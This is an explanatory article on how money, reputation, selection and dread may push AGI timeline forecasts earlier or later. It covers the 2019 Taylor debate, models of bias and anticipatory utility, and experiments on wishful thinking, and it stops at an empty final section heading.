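# Incentives pushing forecasters toward longer AI timelines

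## What does it mean for an incentive to lengthen an AI forecast?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Forecasters disagree about exactly what counts as AGI and when it will arrive. Some of them survey researchers, some build models of computing power, and others trade on prediction markets or argue in public. People use these forecasts to decide how urgently to regulate AI, which research to fund and what to do with the next ten years of their careers.

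People often suspect that forecasters who give the earliest dates are motivated by money and a sense of importance. A company that expects AGI soon can use that forecast to raise capital, and a researcher who expects it soon can believe they are working on the most important problem in the world. The Economist, quoted by the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025), remarked that some of the grandest claims may come "with at least one eye on marketing", and Jessica Taylor made the accusation at length in a 2019 essay. Pressures toward later dates get less attention. Someone who works on preventing harm from AI may dread its arrival and want more years to prepare. An academic may fear looking like a crank, and a sceptic may have built a career on criticising hype.

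### Timelines and milestones

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AGI, or some similar milestone, will arrive. Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster gives a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2036 and 90% by the end of 2075. Those dates are the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of her timeline. The 50th percentile is her median forecast, the date by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. She gives a 40% chance to arrival in the seven years after 2029, 40% to the next 39 years, and 10% to a later date or never.

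When probability is bunched on the early side like this, the single most likely year usually falls before the median, which can confuse readers. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027*, their widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, more than seven months after publication. The note explained that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

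A timeline can lengthen while its median stays the same. If a forecaster moves her 90th percentile from 2075 to 2110 and keeps her median at 2036, she now assigns more probability to a very long wait, but anyone who asks only for her median won't see the change.

The choice of milestone can affect a forecast more than anything else. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts asked about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" meant AI that can accomplish every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" meant the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, explains that full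 automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey defined full automation only by what machines *could* do, and an AI that can do every task can presumably do every occupation made up of those tasks. The two milestones should therefore arrive at about the same time, yet the forecasts put them 69 years apart. Anyone looking for the effect of an incentive has to distinguish it from differences this large.

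Definitions can also be too strict in one way and too loose in another. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the definition on the forecasting site Metaculus includes robotics, which lags behind other abilities, but leaves out the ability to pursue long projects. An AI could meet this definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

"Short" and "long" are relative too. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2025), a survey that first appeared in 2014, found that experts typically gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by some point between 2040 and 2050, and a nine in ten chance by 2075. Someone who said "20 years" in 2015 meant 2035, which was a short timeline because it was well before the experts' even-odds dates. The same answer now means 2046. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *What Happened With Bio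 Anchors?*, current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and even 2043 feels late. So 20 years is now a long timeline among people who follow the subject closely, though it is still somewhat earlier than the typical forecast among experts more broadly.

### The range of forecasts in late 2026

The shortest serious forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) moved its forecast dates earlier after METR, which measures AI abilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. The update forecasts two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually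 all tasks. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group member with the shortest timeline, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the group moved in the right direction but a little too far. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, by 2030. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the step between the two milestones. He argues that even after AI research is automated, matching experts at everything may have to wait for data from other fields.

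The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is at the long end. It regularly polls AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

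| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress much |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Tadepalli | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | Unlikely by the end of 2027 |
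| Markets and computing-power models, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* | Early 2026 | AGI, variously defined | Central estimates in the 2030s |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI, as the panel defines it | Median 2047 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI, as the panel defines it | Median 2050; 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |

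The panel's dates are hard to compare with the others. Panellists forecast the year in which more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance. Without it, the chance of this happening would reach 50% at about the 62nd percentile of the conditional forecast, or around 2057. This estimate is rough because the medians of separate answers do not combine exactly. The survey also closed on May 11, half a year before the update from Lifland and colleagues, so some of the gap between the two ends of the range may come from the age of the forecasts.

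Some forecasts allow no comparison. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". As Lee (2026) complains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the report gives no definition that anyone could use to score this prediction a year from now.

### Three ways an incentive can act

An incentive can change what a person believes, what the person says, or who speaks and which questions they study.

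Incentives change beliefs through motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to favour the conclusion one would like to reach. Forecasting models leave plenty of room for it. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) describes a simple way to estimate when the "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the excess of this multiple over 1 was doubling every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a multiple of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

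The 5-month figure was a judgement. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested something closer to 3.5 months, which would move the date up to late 2027, but Kokotajlo went higher, partly out of deference to colleagues. A forecaster who badly wanted more time could choose 7 months, get a date of early 2029, and still feel honest. The group conceded that they might have been "subconsciously biased" toward confirming their existing views when they chose such numbers, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Wanting to confirm an existing view is also an incentive, and it can push forecasts earlier or later.

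An incentive can change what a forecaster says without changing what she believes. The invented forecaster with the median of 2036 could tell a newspaper that AGI might arrive within three years, or that it might well take until the 2070s. Both statements are consistent with her timeline. If she worries about sounding alarmist, she will prefer the second, and readers will come away with a later date than the one she believes. A reputational incentive, meaning a gain or loss in standing that depends on what one predicts, could therefore open a gap between her private and public forecasts without her saying anything false. The title of *AI 2027* shows how easily one true number can mislead readers toward an earlier date, even when the report discloses the rest of the forecast.

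Selection can change the average forecast without changing what anyone believes or says. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the people who answered one forecasting survey as, to oversimplify, junior AI professionals who expect human-level AI by 2040 and fear the consequences. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus likewise draws people who are "unusually into AI". Selection probably shortens the average forecast in both cases, but it can just as easily lengthen it. If researchers who expect AGI soon leave universities for AI companies, a survey of professors will give later dates than before, even though no professor has changed their mind.

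The choice of questions has a similar effect. Tadepalli observes that METR's report addresses how fast AI is automating AI research, but not whether that automation leads to AI that matches experts in every field, which is where people with long timelines usually disagree. People collect evidence on the questions they have a reason to study. If researchers had put the same effort into measuring the obstacles outside AI research, the published evidence and the forecasts based on it might be different.

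### Bias and noise

The signed error of a forecast is the forecast date minus the actual date, so a positive error means the forecast was too late. Bias is the part of the error that forecasters share, and noise is the part that varies independently between them. If each forecast has a bias of *b* years and noise with a standard deviation of σ years, the average of *n* forecasts has an error of *b* plus noise with a standard deviation of σ/√*n*. With 100 forecasters, a bias of 5 years and a noise standard deviation of 10 years, averaging reduces the noise to 1 year and leaves the 5-year bias unchanged.

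Noise is easy to find in AI forecasts. In the discussion under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one commenter compared his own dates with the update's, then rechecked his numbers, corrected himself, and admitted that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". If his next revision is as likely to be later as earlier, it does little harm to an average. But the formula's assumption that errors are independent is a strong one, because forecasters read one another, and an accidental error that many of them copy shifts the average as a bias would.

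Astral Codex Ten describes both kinds of error in an influential 2020 forecast. The forecast's highest and lowest guesses at the computing power AGI would need roughly cancelled out. But it also underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve, and this error did not cancel out because several smaller mistakes all pushed the predicted date later. Each of those mistakes can be explained without a motive. An incentive would produce errors in the same direction, but so would a shared misreading of the data.

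Whether an incentive creates bias or noise depends on how widely people feel it. Dread shared by most safety researchers would push their average forecast in one direction. If half of them instead wanted urgent funding and so leaned toward earlier dates, the two effects would partly cancel in the average, but each person's forecast would still be distorted. The net bias is the sum of these effects, and its size depends on how much weight each forecaster gets.

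### Why a motive does not refute a forecast

Suppose a reader thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after 2040, and asks an expert who says "after" 80% of the time when that is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Hearing "after" should raise the reader's probability of an arrival after 2040 from 50% to 80%. Now suppose the expert has a strong incentive to say "after", and would say it 90% of the time when it is true and 75% of the time when it is false. The same answer should then raise the reader's probability to only about 55%.

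The incentive has made the expert's statement nearly worthless as evidence. The statement would be evidence for an early arrival only if the expert said "after" more often when it is false than when it is true. A reader who had trusted the expert and then learns of the incentive should move toward earlier dates, but only far enough to undo the shift that came from trusting the expert. Inferring that AGI must be near because someone would like it to be far is a fallacy, a version of the circumstantial ad hominem.

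The fallacy is tempting because people can find a motive for any predicted date. Astral Codex Ten lists accusations that AI forecasters routinely hear, such as that they want to build hype or scare people, that they predict AGI late enough that nobody can check, or that they predict it early enough that they personally will live forever. Since accusations like these can be made against any forecast, they don't help distinguish good forecasts from bad ones.

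A forecaster's motives matter most when the forecaster gives only a date. When the forecaster also explains the reasoning, a reader who distrusts Kokotajlo's 5 months can look up the surveys and substitute another number. Readers can also check a forecast against later events, whatever the forecaster's motives. In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing AI executives' hype. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed his predictions and found that he had underestimated progress. Even if his critics were right about everything that influenced him, they could still be wrong about the direction of his error.

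## How did the argument over which way the pressures run begin?

In July 2019 Jessica Taylor published an essay called "The AI Timelines Scam" on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worried about AI discuss it. Taylor had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. She argued that money and politics distort estimates of when AGI will arrive, especially toward early dates. Several AI researchers answered in the comments that the pressures they knew of pushed estimates toward later dates.

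### Taylor's case

Taylor began with the claims of an unnamed AI organisation. It said that AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, that many of its reasons for thinking so were secret, and that publishing them would help others build AGI sooner. When she described this to a colleague, he called it a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it.

Taylor thought funding explained much of the pressure. Anyone who asks for a large sum has to argue that the project is worth it, and an AI project is worth more if AGI is possible soon. Her example was the Human Brain Project. In 2009 its founder, Henry Markram, predicted a simulated human brain by 2019, and the European Union gave the project 1.3 billion euros, but it never produced the simulated brain. The example shows that a project can get funding despite a wild forecast. To show that the forecast helped attract the money, Taylor would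 have needed to compare how funders treated similar projects with more modest dates.

Fear of rivals can also justify spending. Taylor compared AI to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when the US Air Force exaggerated the Soviet arsenal to argue for building more weapons. Within AI, she cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government programme that started in 1982, cost about $400 million and failed to produce the AI it promised. She heard the same fear in conversations about AI risk: DeepMind or China will build AGI soon, so we have to build it first and make it safe. That argument only works if AGI is near, since there is no need to race this decade for something 50 years away. One reader objected that the source she linked for the missile gap described bad intelligence and political manipulation, which isn't quite the same as lying. Other readers made the same objection to the word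 "scam".

Taylor's last piece of evidence was how AI researchers treat critics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the methods of the day would not lead to AGI, and AI researchers shunned him. In 2018 Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of deep learning (the method behind most modern AI), tweeted an article in which the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio seemed to agree with him. Zachary Lipton, an AI professor, replied that saying something louder is not the same as saying it first. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, complained that Marcus offered no alternative, and a DeepMind researcher objected to his going to the press.

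Taylor pointed out that none of them had said Marcus was wrong. She thought the demand for an alternative was especially harmful. If critics have to propose their own route to AGI before anyone will listen, everyone who is heard has a story about how AGI might come soon.

The mechanism is clever, but Taylor's examples fit it badly. Lipton joined the discussion to say that she had quoted him slightly out of context and that he was considerably more sceptical about near-term AGI than Marcus was. LeCun was telling the public that truly intelligent machines were very far away. Another commenter noted that Dreyfus had annoyed researchers who thought AGI was close, while Marcus annoyed researchers who thought hardly anyone serious believed this. Taylor added a note conceding that some of Marcus's opponents promoted long timelines, and said her complaint was about their norms. Those norms may well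 have protected deep learning from criticism, but they are weak evidence of pressure toward early dates when the people enforcing them also say in public that AGI is far off.

She ended with a survey in which 73% of technology executives said they expected AGI within ten years, by 2029. We can't use a figure like this to measure distortion unless we already know what the executives should have believed.

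### The replies from researchers

Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that academia and most of industry had a much lower opinion of the "AGI in 20 years" view than Taylor's essay implied. This was one person's impression, though he was well placed to form it. It is compatible with her survey, because executives and professors answer to different people.

A view can have a poor reputation for good reasons, as creationism does among biologists because the evidence is against it. Reputation distorts a forecast only when it makes people drop or hide a belief that the evidence supports. In this case the scorn looks excessive in hindsight, since twenty years from 2019 is 2039, well inside the range that Astral Codex Ten gives for today's discussion. But academics might have been too dismissive because they misjudged the technology, not because they were protecting their reputations.

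Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind who posts as Vika, gave a reason why reputation might matter. She said that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers, who associated short ones with hype. Many of them feared that the field would lose credibility and funding when the hype collapsed. This was especially true of those who had lived through an "AI winter", one of the periods in the mid-1970s and late 1980s when disappointed promises cut funding and interest in AI. A long timeline seemed to them more scientifically respectable. (Sarah Constantin, another participant, also described professionals preparing for a collapse of the hype.)

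Taylor and Krakovna both appealed to funding and came to opposite conclusions. They could both be right, because predicting an early date raises money now and loses money later. Suppose a researcher can raise an extra $10 million today by promising AGI within ten years. The promise has an 80% chance of failing, and failure would cost her $30 million in lost grants at the end of the decade. If she discounts future money at 5% a year, the expected loss is worth about $14.7 million today, so she does better not to make the promise. At 10% a year, the loss is worth only about $9.3 million, and the promise pays. It also pays at either rate if her colleagues bear nine tenths of the loss. A founder who plans to sell his company in three years and a professor with a laboratory to run for another 25 can therefore feel opposite pressures from the same funders.

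Krakovna supported her account with links to public statements by LeCun, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, all saying that AGI was far away. These statements don't establish that fear of another AI winter motivated them, since researchers who simply found the evidence for AGI unconvincing would have said the same.

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, listed three pressures toward late dates. If people think AGI is near, governments may regulate AI research. Researchers may face uncomfortable questions about their responsibility for what they build. And people who talk about AGI may sound as if they are describing science fiction. Helen Toner, in the first post of her newsletter, recalls that people with long timelines would sometimes dismiss the problems of AGI as "science fiction" and turn to harms that AI was already causing. Her account shows that the label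 was used, but not whether anybody changed a forecast to avoid it.

Kulveit's best argument concerned people who say that AGI is unrealistic or very far away, but that narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, will have profound practical uses. They get most of the benefits of working on something important and don't have to think about what happens if machines outdo people at everything. If incentives shaped opinion, many researchers should have come to hold this view.

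Many of them did hold something like this view in 2019, but an honest person who looked at the AI of the time and found it useful but limited would have said the same. The combination also doesn't suit everyone. A nonprofit that raises money to prevent an AGI disaster gains little from saying that AGI is remote. And the people Toner describes set AGI aside to work on bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions, which raise uncomfortable questions about AI too.

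One more commenter described a pressure that affects only what people say. Taylor had admitted that she would have written a different essay, or none, if she had found the technical case for near-term AGI convincing. The commenter thought the "none" mattered because someone who expects AGI soon, on the grounds that two known techniques would work well together, may keep quiet for fear that a reader will combine them, while people who think AGI is distant can argue freely. Long timelines would then look better supported in public debate than they are in private. Another participant suggested that forecasters could at least publish their probabilities and say roughly how much of their reasoning they were holding back.

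Taylor's colleague had called this same secrecy a really good lie. An outsider who hears "AGI is near, but we can't tell you why" has little way of knowing whether the speaker is responsibly withholding reasons or has none.

### Could someone have written the opposite essay?

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who now writes Astral Codex Ten, made the most general objection. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic. But most of the people he knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits, and they hadn't got their views from business. (Another commenter answered that nonprofits and universities have incentives of their own, because people seek their advice when a technology seems dangerous.)

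Alexander then compared Taylor's essay to an attack on the Democratic Party that lists all the biases that might lead Americans to support the party, without addressing whether similar biases lead others to support the Republicans. He thought she could have written an equally compelling essay about bias toward long timelines. If so, readers should learn nothing from the one she did write, just as they learn nothing from an expert who would say "after 2040" whether or not it was true.

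But suppose the chance of such an essay was 90% if the pressures mostly favour early dates, and 60% if they mostly favour late ones. A reader who thought the two equally likely should, after seeing the essay, put 60% on the pressures favouring early dates. So Taylor only had to show that the opposite essay would have been harder to write, not that it was impossible.

She replied that she could not have written an equally compelling essay about bias toward long timelines without lying, and probably not even by lying if the essay had to be plausible. Lawyers can argue for anything, she said, but judges still hear cases because some turn out stronger than others. She couldn't prove that no equally strong case existed for the other side, because that would mean proving a negative. Even if someone found pressures toward late dates, she argued, they would not negate the ones already found. She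 also thought an essay on how Democrats market themselves was useful even if it didn't cover Republicans.

The comments under Taylor's essay count against the first of these claims. In one discussion, Christiano, Krakovna and Kulveit outlined the opposite essay, in which the pressures favor longer timelines, and none of them seems to have been lying. Taylor had granted earlier, in her exchange with Alexander, that there was reason to expect distortion toward mainstream opinions, among which she included medium-to-long timelines. But an outline is easier to produce than a full essay, and her opponents had no example as concrete as the Human Brain Project, with its date, sum of money and failure.

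Taylor was right that one pressure doesn't make another disappear. But her conclusion that people were "being duped into believing a lie" depends on the combined effect of all the pressures. Suppose the pressures she described make the typical forecast four years too early, and the ones Krakovna described make it three years too late. With no other errors, the forecast is one year too early. A reader who knows only about Taylor's pressures will add four years and end up three years too late. The court analogy has the same weakness, because a judge hears both sides before giving a verdict.

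To find out which way the pressures run, Alexander suggested a structured comparison of the biases on each side, for example by surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying.

### When naming a bias is informative

On 17 July 2019 Alexander published *Caution On Bias Arguments* on his blog. The post generalises his objection that people can find a motive for any AI forecast, though it doesn't mention Taylor or AI timelines. He argued that people can name a bias behind any opinion and can invent new ones when they run out. People also tend to notice the biases that work against their own side. In one experiment, pro-Israel viewers thought a video meant to be neutral favoured the Palestinians, and pro-Palestinian viewers thought it favoured Israel.

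It can even be hard to tell which person is biased. When a teacher and a plumber argue about cutting teachers' pay, the teacher has more at stake but probably also knows more about teaching. Alexander found no clear rule for deciding whether a stake should make us trust someone more or less. AI forecasts often raise this problem. An engineer at a leading AI company may own shares that rise with expectations of AGI, and may also have seen systems that nobody outside the company has.

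His last complaint was that people can't do much with an accusation of bias. They usually know already that their background may have shaped their opinion. When they reexamine the opinion, it still seems right, and they don't know what to do next.

Alexander allowed three conditions under which naming someone else's bias in public can help:

- **It is new information.** Readers may be surprised to learn that a drug's manufacturer ran the study that found the drug effective.
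- **Someone has quantified it.** If 90% of social scientists are registered Democrats, critics can do more than trade stories about which way the field leans.
- **A less biased source exists.** A reader who distrusts drug companies can turn to studies by laboratories with no link to them.

He made exceptions for private conversations between people who trust each other and for examining one's own biases. He thought he was probably biased against communism because many communists he had met were nasty to him, so he went looking for good communist arguments.

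Neither side in the 2019 argument does very well by these standards. Most readers already knew that companies exaggerate to raise money. Christiano's and Krakovna's reports about the mood among researchers were probably more surprising to outsiders, but they included no numbers. Taylor cited a figure, 73% of executives, but it counted everyone who held a belief, whether or not they held it because of an incentive. Similarly, Alexander's example, the share of social scientists who are Democrats, doesn't show how much their politics changed their findings. Taylor referred readers who wanted the technical arguments to Marcus, who was not clearly a less biased source, since his reputation rested on criticising deep learning.

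Readers could get further by arguing about AI directly. One commenter read a preliminary document containing Taylor's own estimate and traced most of the disagreement to one guess. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, had learned Go by playing a very large number of games against itself. Taylor was 99% sure that, to reach human level, an AI would need more than 10,000 times as many simulated lifetimes as AlphaZero had played games. The commenter put the chance nearer 50%. Taylor answered that acting strategically in the world for a month is much harder to learn than playing one game of Go. They didn't settle the question, but each now knew what evidence would change the other's estimated date.

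### Flipping the sign

Later writers have continued to explain timelines by incentives, but many of their explanations could just as easily support the opposite conclusion. Kulveit thought that researchers might resist early dates because a belief in near-term AGI invites regulation. The essay *AGI Hype* argues that companies avoid regulation by saying AGI is near. It calls their talk of AGI a marketing strategy and a "policy red herring" that keeps officials busy with existential dangers when they could be working on intellectual property, algorithmic transparency or the concentration of power. Whether fear of regulation pushes people in AI toward longer or shorter timelines therefore depends on which laws they fear most.

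Taylor's argument about funding can be reversed in the same way, though hers is still the version most people know. Hanna and Bender (2025) begin *The Myth of AGI* with Masayoshi Son, head of the investment company SoftBank, announcing at the launch of the Stargate data-centre project that "AGI is coming very, very soon". They argue that the vagueness of the term helps technology executives avoid accountability while they collect billions in private investment and public money. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (September 2026), the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx argues that predictions of catastrophe can serve the same purpose because they bring press coverage and impress investors.

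If both promises and warnings about AI raise money, then modest claims are the only ones a company couldn't be making for the money. A LessWrong essay from early 2026, *if the superintelligence were near fallacy*, argues that companies make modest claims for the money too. According to the essay, nearly all investors look at revenue and don't believe in superintelligence, so an executive who privately plans to have a superintelligence invent 100 new drugs can't tell them so. He has to promise a cut of online shopping sales instead, and a company that promises advertisements in ChatGPT has to deliver them a year later or lose its investors' confidence. On this account, the need for money makes AI companies talk and behave as though AGI were further away than they think. Hanna and Bender quote Son to show what investors want to hear, but the essay names him as one of the few exceptions among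 investors.

The same essay makes fun of sceptics for concluding that an AI company's AI doesn't work whether the company is hiring or cutting costs. They also take the cost-cutting as a sign that the company is unprofitable. By Alexander's reasoning, neither observation should change anyone's mind. But the author's own story has a similar problem, since a company that sells advertisements because it expects nothing better from AI would look much the same from outside. The author admits that many of the claims are inferences without sources.

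The two stories about investors lead to different predictions about private conversations. If Taylor's version is right, a company should bring its dates forward for almost any potential investor. If the LessWrong version is right, it should give early dates to believers like Son and talk to a pension fund about revenue. Someone with access to one company's presentations to both kinds of investor in the same month could check which happens more often.

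## Do dread and the wish for more time make safety researchers expect AI later?

The 2019 argument was mostly about rewards from other people, such as grants and respect. A safety researcher can also have private motives to expect AGI later. If she thinks AGI might kill her children, she will find it less frightening to believe that it is 30 years away than three. She may also want time to finish research that would take most of those 30 years.

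### The price of a frightening belief

Economists use the term "anticipatory utility" for the pleasure or pain people feel now about something they expect later. A patient waiting for a test result dreads a bad diagnosis whether or not she is ill, so a comforting belief has some value to her before anyone knows if it's true. But she also uses her beliefs to make decisions, and a false belief will make those decisions worse.

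A toy model shows how she might trade these off. Let *p* be the probability of AGI by some date that the evidence supports, and *q* the probability she ends up believing. *A* measures how much dread each unit of probability causes her, and *C* how much she loses by being wrong. Suppose her belief settles where the total cost is smallest:

cost = A·q + C·(q − p)²

Setting the derivative, A + 2C(q − p), to zero gives

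q = p − A/(2C)

With p = 0.5, A = 0.2 and C = 0.5, she believes 0.3. This lowers her dread by 0.04 compared with believing the truth, but the error makes her 0.02 worse off.

This can move a median by nearly a decade. Suppose the evidence supports a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, ten years from now, and AGI has the same chance of arriving in each year if it hasn't arrived already. Someone who gives only a 30% chance by that date has a median in 2046.

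A small distortion reduces dread by much more than it harms decisions. If she lowers her probability from 0.50 to 0.49, her dread falls by 0.002 and her loss from the error is 0.00005. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) makes the same point for a much wider class of decisions. In their theory, people hold whatever beliefs make them happiest on average over their lives, counting both how they feel about the future and the effects of bad decisions. Some optimism almost always leaves them better off, and they are more biased when mistakes do them little harm. The process is subconscious, so people can't recover the truth by subtracting their own bias.

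It isn't obvious whether misjudging the date of AGI hurts a safety researcher much. She plans her career around that date, so an error hurts her more than it would hurt a dentist. But one person's belief hardly changes whether AGI goes well. If every safety researcher expected AGI ten years too late, the world might be much worse off, even though each of them lost very little by sharing the error.

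The model also leaves out other ways to feel better. Someone who gives a 50% chance to AGI by 2036, and a 40% chance to disaster if it comes, implicitly estimates a 20% chance of disaster from AGI arriving by then. She can halve that estimate by believing that AGI is half as likely to arrive by 2036, or that it is half as likely to cause disaster if it does. She can also avoid thinking about it. Dread could therefore distort her view of AI without changing her timeline.

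### Shocks and lost money in the laboratory

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) provides the best experimental evidence that fear produces comforting beliefs. It reports five experiments with 1,714 participants. In the first, 60 people in Amsterdam watched a striped patch flash on a screen for 0.15 seconds and said whether it tilted left or right. They knew in advance which tilt brought a one in three chance of an electric shock within the next eight seconds. Their answers had no effect on the shocks, and accurate answers could earn them money, so they had good reason to report what they saw.

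The researchers measured wishful thinking as accuracy on harmless patterns minus accuracy on dangerous ones. They varied which tilt was dangerous, so a habit of answering "left" couldn't produce a gap. The later experiments were online and used money instead of shocks.

| Experiment | Participants | What they could lose | What they had to judge | Gap in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
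| 1 | 60 | Comfort (an electric shock) | Tilt of one patch | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | £0.10 or £5 | Tilt of one patch | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | £1 | Overall lean of eight patches | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | £1 | Whether most of 100 dots were red or blue | 8.5 |
| 5 | 600 | £0.50, described as a loss or as a missed gain | Tilt of one patch | 14 for losses, about −5 for gains |

Over the first four experiments, participants were right about 78.1% of harmless patterns and 69.8% of dangerous ones. In trials with no money at risk, their accuracy fell between the two figures, as expected if they were leaning toward the safe answer rather than being distracted by fear. They also did not seem to think their answers could prevent a loss. The 81% who correctly explained what caused the losses had a gap of 8.3 points between harmless and dangerous patterns, close to the 9.7 points among everyone else.

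The gap is larger than the change in belief. If dangerous and harmless patterns were equally common, these participants would have reported danger about 46% of the time instead of 50%, an underestimate of about 4 points. In the second experiment, where the gap was largest, the underestimate was about 8 points. Both are far smaller than the toy model's 20 points. In the 2036 example, a 4-point shift would delay the median by about 15 months, and an 8-point shift by a little under three years. Engelmann and colleagues warn that their effect sizes depend heavily on the setting, so these delays only give a sense of scale.

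Ambiguity mattered in every experiment that varied it. In the first, the gap was about 8 points for the hardest-to-read patches and about 2.5 points for the others.

Paying participants more for correct answers mostly didn't reduce wishful thinking. The researchers multiplied the payment by between 20 and 200. Participants took longer and said they concentrated harder, but the gap didn't shrink in the first three experiments. The fourth experiment differed in giving participants up to 40 seconds, so they could count the dots. A higher payment reduced wishful thinking among those who sometimes counted, but made no difference among those who never did. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed almost no gap.

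These results count against the formula, which Engelmann and colleagues had tested in a very similar form. A larger *C* should have reduced the bias, but paying people more for accuracy helped only when trying harder helped them see better. A larger *A* should have increased the bias. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made participants more anxious but widened the gap by only 2.7 points, which could easily be chance.

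They suggest that people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by how ambiguous the evidence is, but not beyond it. On this account, a forecaster who could defend any probability between 0.35 and 0.6 would settle near 0.35, whether she was uneasy or terrified. That is worrying for AI forecasts because the evidence is so ambiguous. When Kokotajlo had to judge how quickly AI's boost to programmers was growing, he couldn't check his answer by counting, as he could have with a row of dots.

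### Where the effect fades or reverses

In the fifth experiment, half the participants started with £16 and lost 50p whenever a bad pattern appeared. The other half started with nothing and gained 50p whenever a good pattern appeared. Both groups could expect to finish with £8. The first group showed the usual wishful thinking, but the second group was slightly more accurate about patterns that brought them nothing than about patterns that brought them money. Some may have been hedging, since a correct "no gain" answer could still win them the accuracy bonus.

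Earlier experiments mostly used gains, which may be why they found so little. Engelmann and colleagues describe one by Alexander Coutts that found wishful thinking in one task out of three, and one by Kai Barron that found none. They also cite a 2007 review by Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl of many studies on how people judge outcomes they want. Wanting an outcome made people more likely to predict it, but didn't reliably change the probabilities they gave. A timeline is a set of probabilities, so dread might lead someone to say "it won't happen this decade" but have much less effect on the probability she gives in a survey.

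Some people instead expect the worst to avoid disappointment, which psychologists call "defensive pessimism." Engelmann and colleagues found that participants who said they spent a lot of time imagining what could go wrong tended to show less wishful thinking, though the link was clear only after the researchers excluded people who had found the instructions difficult. Differences between individuals were also fairly stable, with a correlation of about 0.5 between a person's bias in one half of the trials and in the other. Safety researchers' work involves imagining what could go wrong. If it attracts defensive pessimists, dread may lengthen their forecasts less than other people's, or may even shorten them.

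The finding about ambiguity probably applies to AI forecasts better than any other result from these experiments. The effect of years of dread is much harder to predict. In the experiment with shocks, wishful thinking was more than twice as strong in the first half as in the second, though this may have been chance, while in the third experiment it grew over time. Participants also had no way to prevent the harm, whereas safety researchers are trying to prevent harm from AI. Engelmann and colleagues don't know whether people would think less wishfully if they could prevent the harm.

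Forecasters also have more time to think, and they have colleagues who will object to a weak argument. That should reduce individual bias, but it won't do much about a bias their colleagues share.

### What researchers report about themselves

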